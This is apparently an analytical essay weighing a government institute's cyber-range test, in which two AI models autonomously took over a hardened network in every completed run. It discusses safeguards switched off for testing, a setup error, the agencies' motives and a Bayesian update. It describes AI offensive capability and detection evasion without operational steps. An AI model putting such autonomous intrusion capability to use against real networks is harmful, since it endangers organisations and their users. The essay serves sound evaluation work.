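AISI also reported that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. This is a judgement by AISI's staff rather than a score, but it suggests that the models did more than apply known techniques.

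Readers can see much of this evidence, including the number of runs, the times, the costs and the conditions, but they cannot repeat the test.

### Safeguards, defenders and the setup error

The tests were run with the safeguards off, so the results do not describe the product that OpenAI sells. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk cyber requests. A more permissive version goes only to approved security users, whom OpenAI monitors.

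The lack of active defenders is a more serious limit. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for an intruder or trying to stop one. AISI said its results could not show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that testers add active defenders because models are close to mastering systems that lack them.

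Other tests give some idea of how the models might fare against defenders. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, so the September model had gained the ability to take over a network without becoming much better at hiding. A median run of 15.4 hours would also give a security team time to notice the attack, although the fastest run could finish overnight.

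The setup error is harder to weigh. A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI said they effectively started with a foothold in the network. Such a head start can matter. RAND saw one AI model save time and money by building on another model's progress in breaking into a system.

GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network with the same error and failed, which suggests that the extra access did not make the range trivial. The difference between the two models is also too large to put down to luck. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the chance that all three failures would be Sol's and all 12 successes GPT-6.2 Astra's would be 1 in 455 if the two were equally able.

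But Sol's failure shows only that the access was not enough by itself. The Astra models may have needed both the access and their greater skill. To find out, AISI would have to run them from the starting point it had planned.

| Model | With the extra access | With the access AISI intended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded | Would very probably have failed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | Unknown |
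| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every run | Unknown |

Sol's result also doesn't show how far apart the models are. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. If more time or tokens would have been enough, part of the newer models' advantage is efficiency.

AISI plans to separate the two starting points, outside and inside the network, in the next version of the range. Its description of the current results as "a floor, not a ceiling" is fair for a model that already has a foothold, since AISI may not have drawn out everything the models can do. But the error could have made the results overstate what a model can do when it starts outside.

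### Independence, motive and surprise

AISI's results and the NCSC's statement should count as one piece of evidence, because the NCSC reviewed the range's design and based its warning on what happened there. NCSC staff also have a small interest in describing the network as well secured, because they had approved it. That might have affected their choice of the word "hardened", but it could not have affected the scores, since a model either took over the network or did not.

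AISI's test is more independent of OpenAI because AISI designed the range and ran the test, though OpenAI supplied the models. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", its level for models that can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI's results support that rating, and they should matter more to someone who distrusted OpenAI's account than to someone who had already accepted it.

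The NCSC had an obvious reason to publicise the result. A month earlier it had blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment in resilience. Haigh's post supports the same campaign. In it, Haigh asks organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install patches within hours and retire old technology. The NCSC acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

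This was also at least the NCSC's fourth public warning about AI and cyber attacks in 71 days. Martin reported the first in September, and two more followed in November. The agency would therefore probably have issued some warning around the start of December whatever the models could do. Unlike the other three, though, this one was based on a test of the newest models.

Both bodies also published information that weakened their own case. AISI disclosed its setup error, and the NCSC wrote that attacks of this kind would likely be detectable. An agency that only wanted to frighten company boards would have left that out. Nothing in the NCSC's record suggests that it tends to exaggerate, since its main error on capability so far was to underestimate automated attacks.

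The result surprised AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete. Constantin reports that he wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Surprise among informed people is useful evidence because it suggests that the result was unlikely at the rate of progress they had assumed. The admission was also slightly awkward, because AISI had spent five months on the test and the first subjects beat it.

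There are two reasons not to give that surprise too much weight. De Zoete expressed it after the test, and a forecast published beforehand would have been more convincing. AISI had also repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, so people there had been expecting too little for months. Part of the reason was the time it took to build the range. By AISI's figures, the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so a test that looks hard when it is designed may be much easier by the time it is ready.

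### Level, growth since April and real organisations

The test's strongest evidence is about the level of capability. It leaves little doubt that the two Astra models can take over a small, well-secured network without human help if they start with a foothold, face no active defenders and have no safeguards. They did so in all 23 completed runs.

However, Irregular evidently used a stricter standard for "hardened" than AISI did. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", yet the same model beat Zero Energy every time it finished a run. Some real organisations may meet Irregular's standard.

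The AI Security Institute described "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". The evidence comes from two different test networks. In the spring, the best models still often failed on the first, a weakly defended network called "The Last Ones". *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. By November, two models were beating a harder network every time.

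That is good evidence that capability rose a lot, but it does not give a rate. AISI could not say how much harder Zero Energy is than "The Last Ones", and it has not reported running any of the April models on Zero Energy. Running Mythos Preview on it would be a simple way to help compare the two ranges. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the comparison between July and November covers only OpenAI.

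A pass-or-fail test can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 4% of its attacks (0.9^30). At 99% per step, it completes about 74%. Real models can often recover from a mistake, so their success rate rises less steeply, but small gains in basic skill can still turn almost constant failure into regular success.

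Irregular's results fit this explanation. On its short tests of network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 100%. In vulnerability research, the scores were 85% and 100%. These differences are modest, yet GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra never failed it in a completed run. The term "step change" may therefore be accurate about what an attacker could accomplish with the models but misleading about how their underlying skills grew.

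The fall in time and cost shows that progress continued after September. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra, was about 2.8 times as fast and cost about 61% less. But two models are too few to show that the pace was changing. Both models succeed every time, so Zero Energy can no longer measure improvement in success rate.

The test is weakest as evidence of the risk to real organisations. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This could make it harder to attack than a real network, because there are fewer ways in, or easier, because there is less to search. An attacker would also need a version of the model without working safeguards.

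Martin reports that on 24 November, a week before Haigh's post, the NCSC wrote of AI-assisted attacks that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". This is consistent with the December statement, because criminals had not yet caught up with what the best models could do in a laboratory.

The low cost is still a reason for concern, because attackers do not need to succeed reliably. If each attempt cost $168 and only one in a hundred worked, a successful break-in would cost about $16,800, much less than a criminal might demand from a large company. This is the best argument for the NCSC's advice, and it holds whether or not progress has sped up.

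### How far to update

The hypothetical reader again starts with a 20% belief in faster growth, which here means that hacking ability has grown faster since April than before. The evidence is that OpenAI's two newest models beat a hard new range in every completed run on first use, while its July model never did.

If growth had sped up, the chance of such a result might be 0.6. If growth had continued at its already fast rate, the chance depends on how much weight AISI's surprise deserves. A reader who trusts AISI's expectations might put it at 0.15, and one who thinks its forecasts were too low might put it at 0.3. The likelihood ratio in favour of a speed-up is then between 2 and 4.

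If the setup error made the range much easier, success was more probable in either case, and the ratio falls.

| Assumption | Chance of the result if growth sped up | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | The reader's 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error unimportant, AISI's surprise fully trusted | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 50% |
| Error unimportant, surprise discounted | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 33% |
| Error made the range much easier | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |

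A reader who can't decide whether the error mattered should average the chances and then divide. If the error is given an even chance of having mattered, the ratio is between about 1.7 and 2.1, and the final probability is 30% to 34%. These inputs are guesses, but the conclusion is fairly stable. The test should make a speed-up since April more believable, but not enough to assume that one happened.

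The NCSC's statement adds almost no evidence beyond the test result. After such a result, NCSC officials would have written much the same post whether or not growth had sped up, so the statement's own likelihood ratio is close to 1. Someone who counted the test and the statement separately, each with a ratio of 4, would put the probability that growth had sped up at 80% instead of 50%.

The setup error matters more for another claim, that GPT-6.2 Astra could have broken into the same network from outside. Suppose a reader initially gives this claim a 50% chance. If the model could do it, it would almost certainly also have won every run with the extra access, say with 95% probability. If it could not, it would have won every run only because of the error. A reader who puts the chance of that at 10% should end up about 90% confident in the claim, and one who puts it at 60% should end up only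 61% confident. AISI's next version of the range should largely settle the matter, so there is little reason to hold a firm view before then.

### A checklist for the next warning

1. Find the officials' own words and sort each claim into level, growth, safeguards, spread or expected harm.
2. Identify the trigger from dates, links and named tests. If there is no sign of new evidence, treat the warning as precautionary.
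3. Look for scores, the number of attempts and the test conditions. Give secret evidence extra weight only if officials say they have it.
4. Check whether older models took the same test. Without them, a high score says little about growth.
5. For each flaw in the test, work out which claim it weakens. The same flaw may ruin one conclusion and leave another intact.
6. Count all the bodies that rely on one test or one company's account as a single source.
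7. Estimate how likely these officials were to warn anyway, given their motives and how often they do it.
8. Compare their earlier forecasts with what happened, scoring capability and harm separately.
9. Choose a range for the likelihood ratio, update, and note which future result would change the answer.
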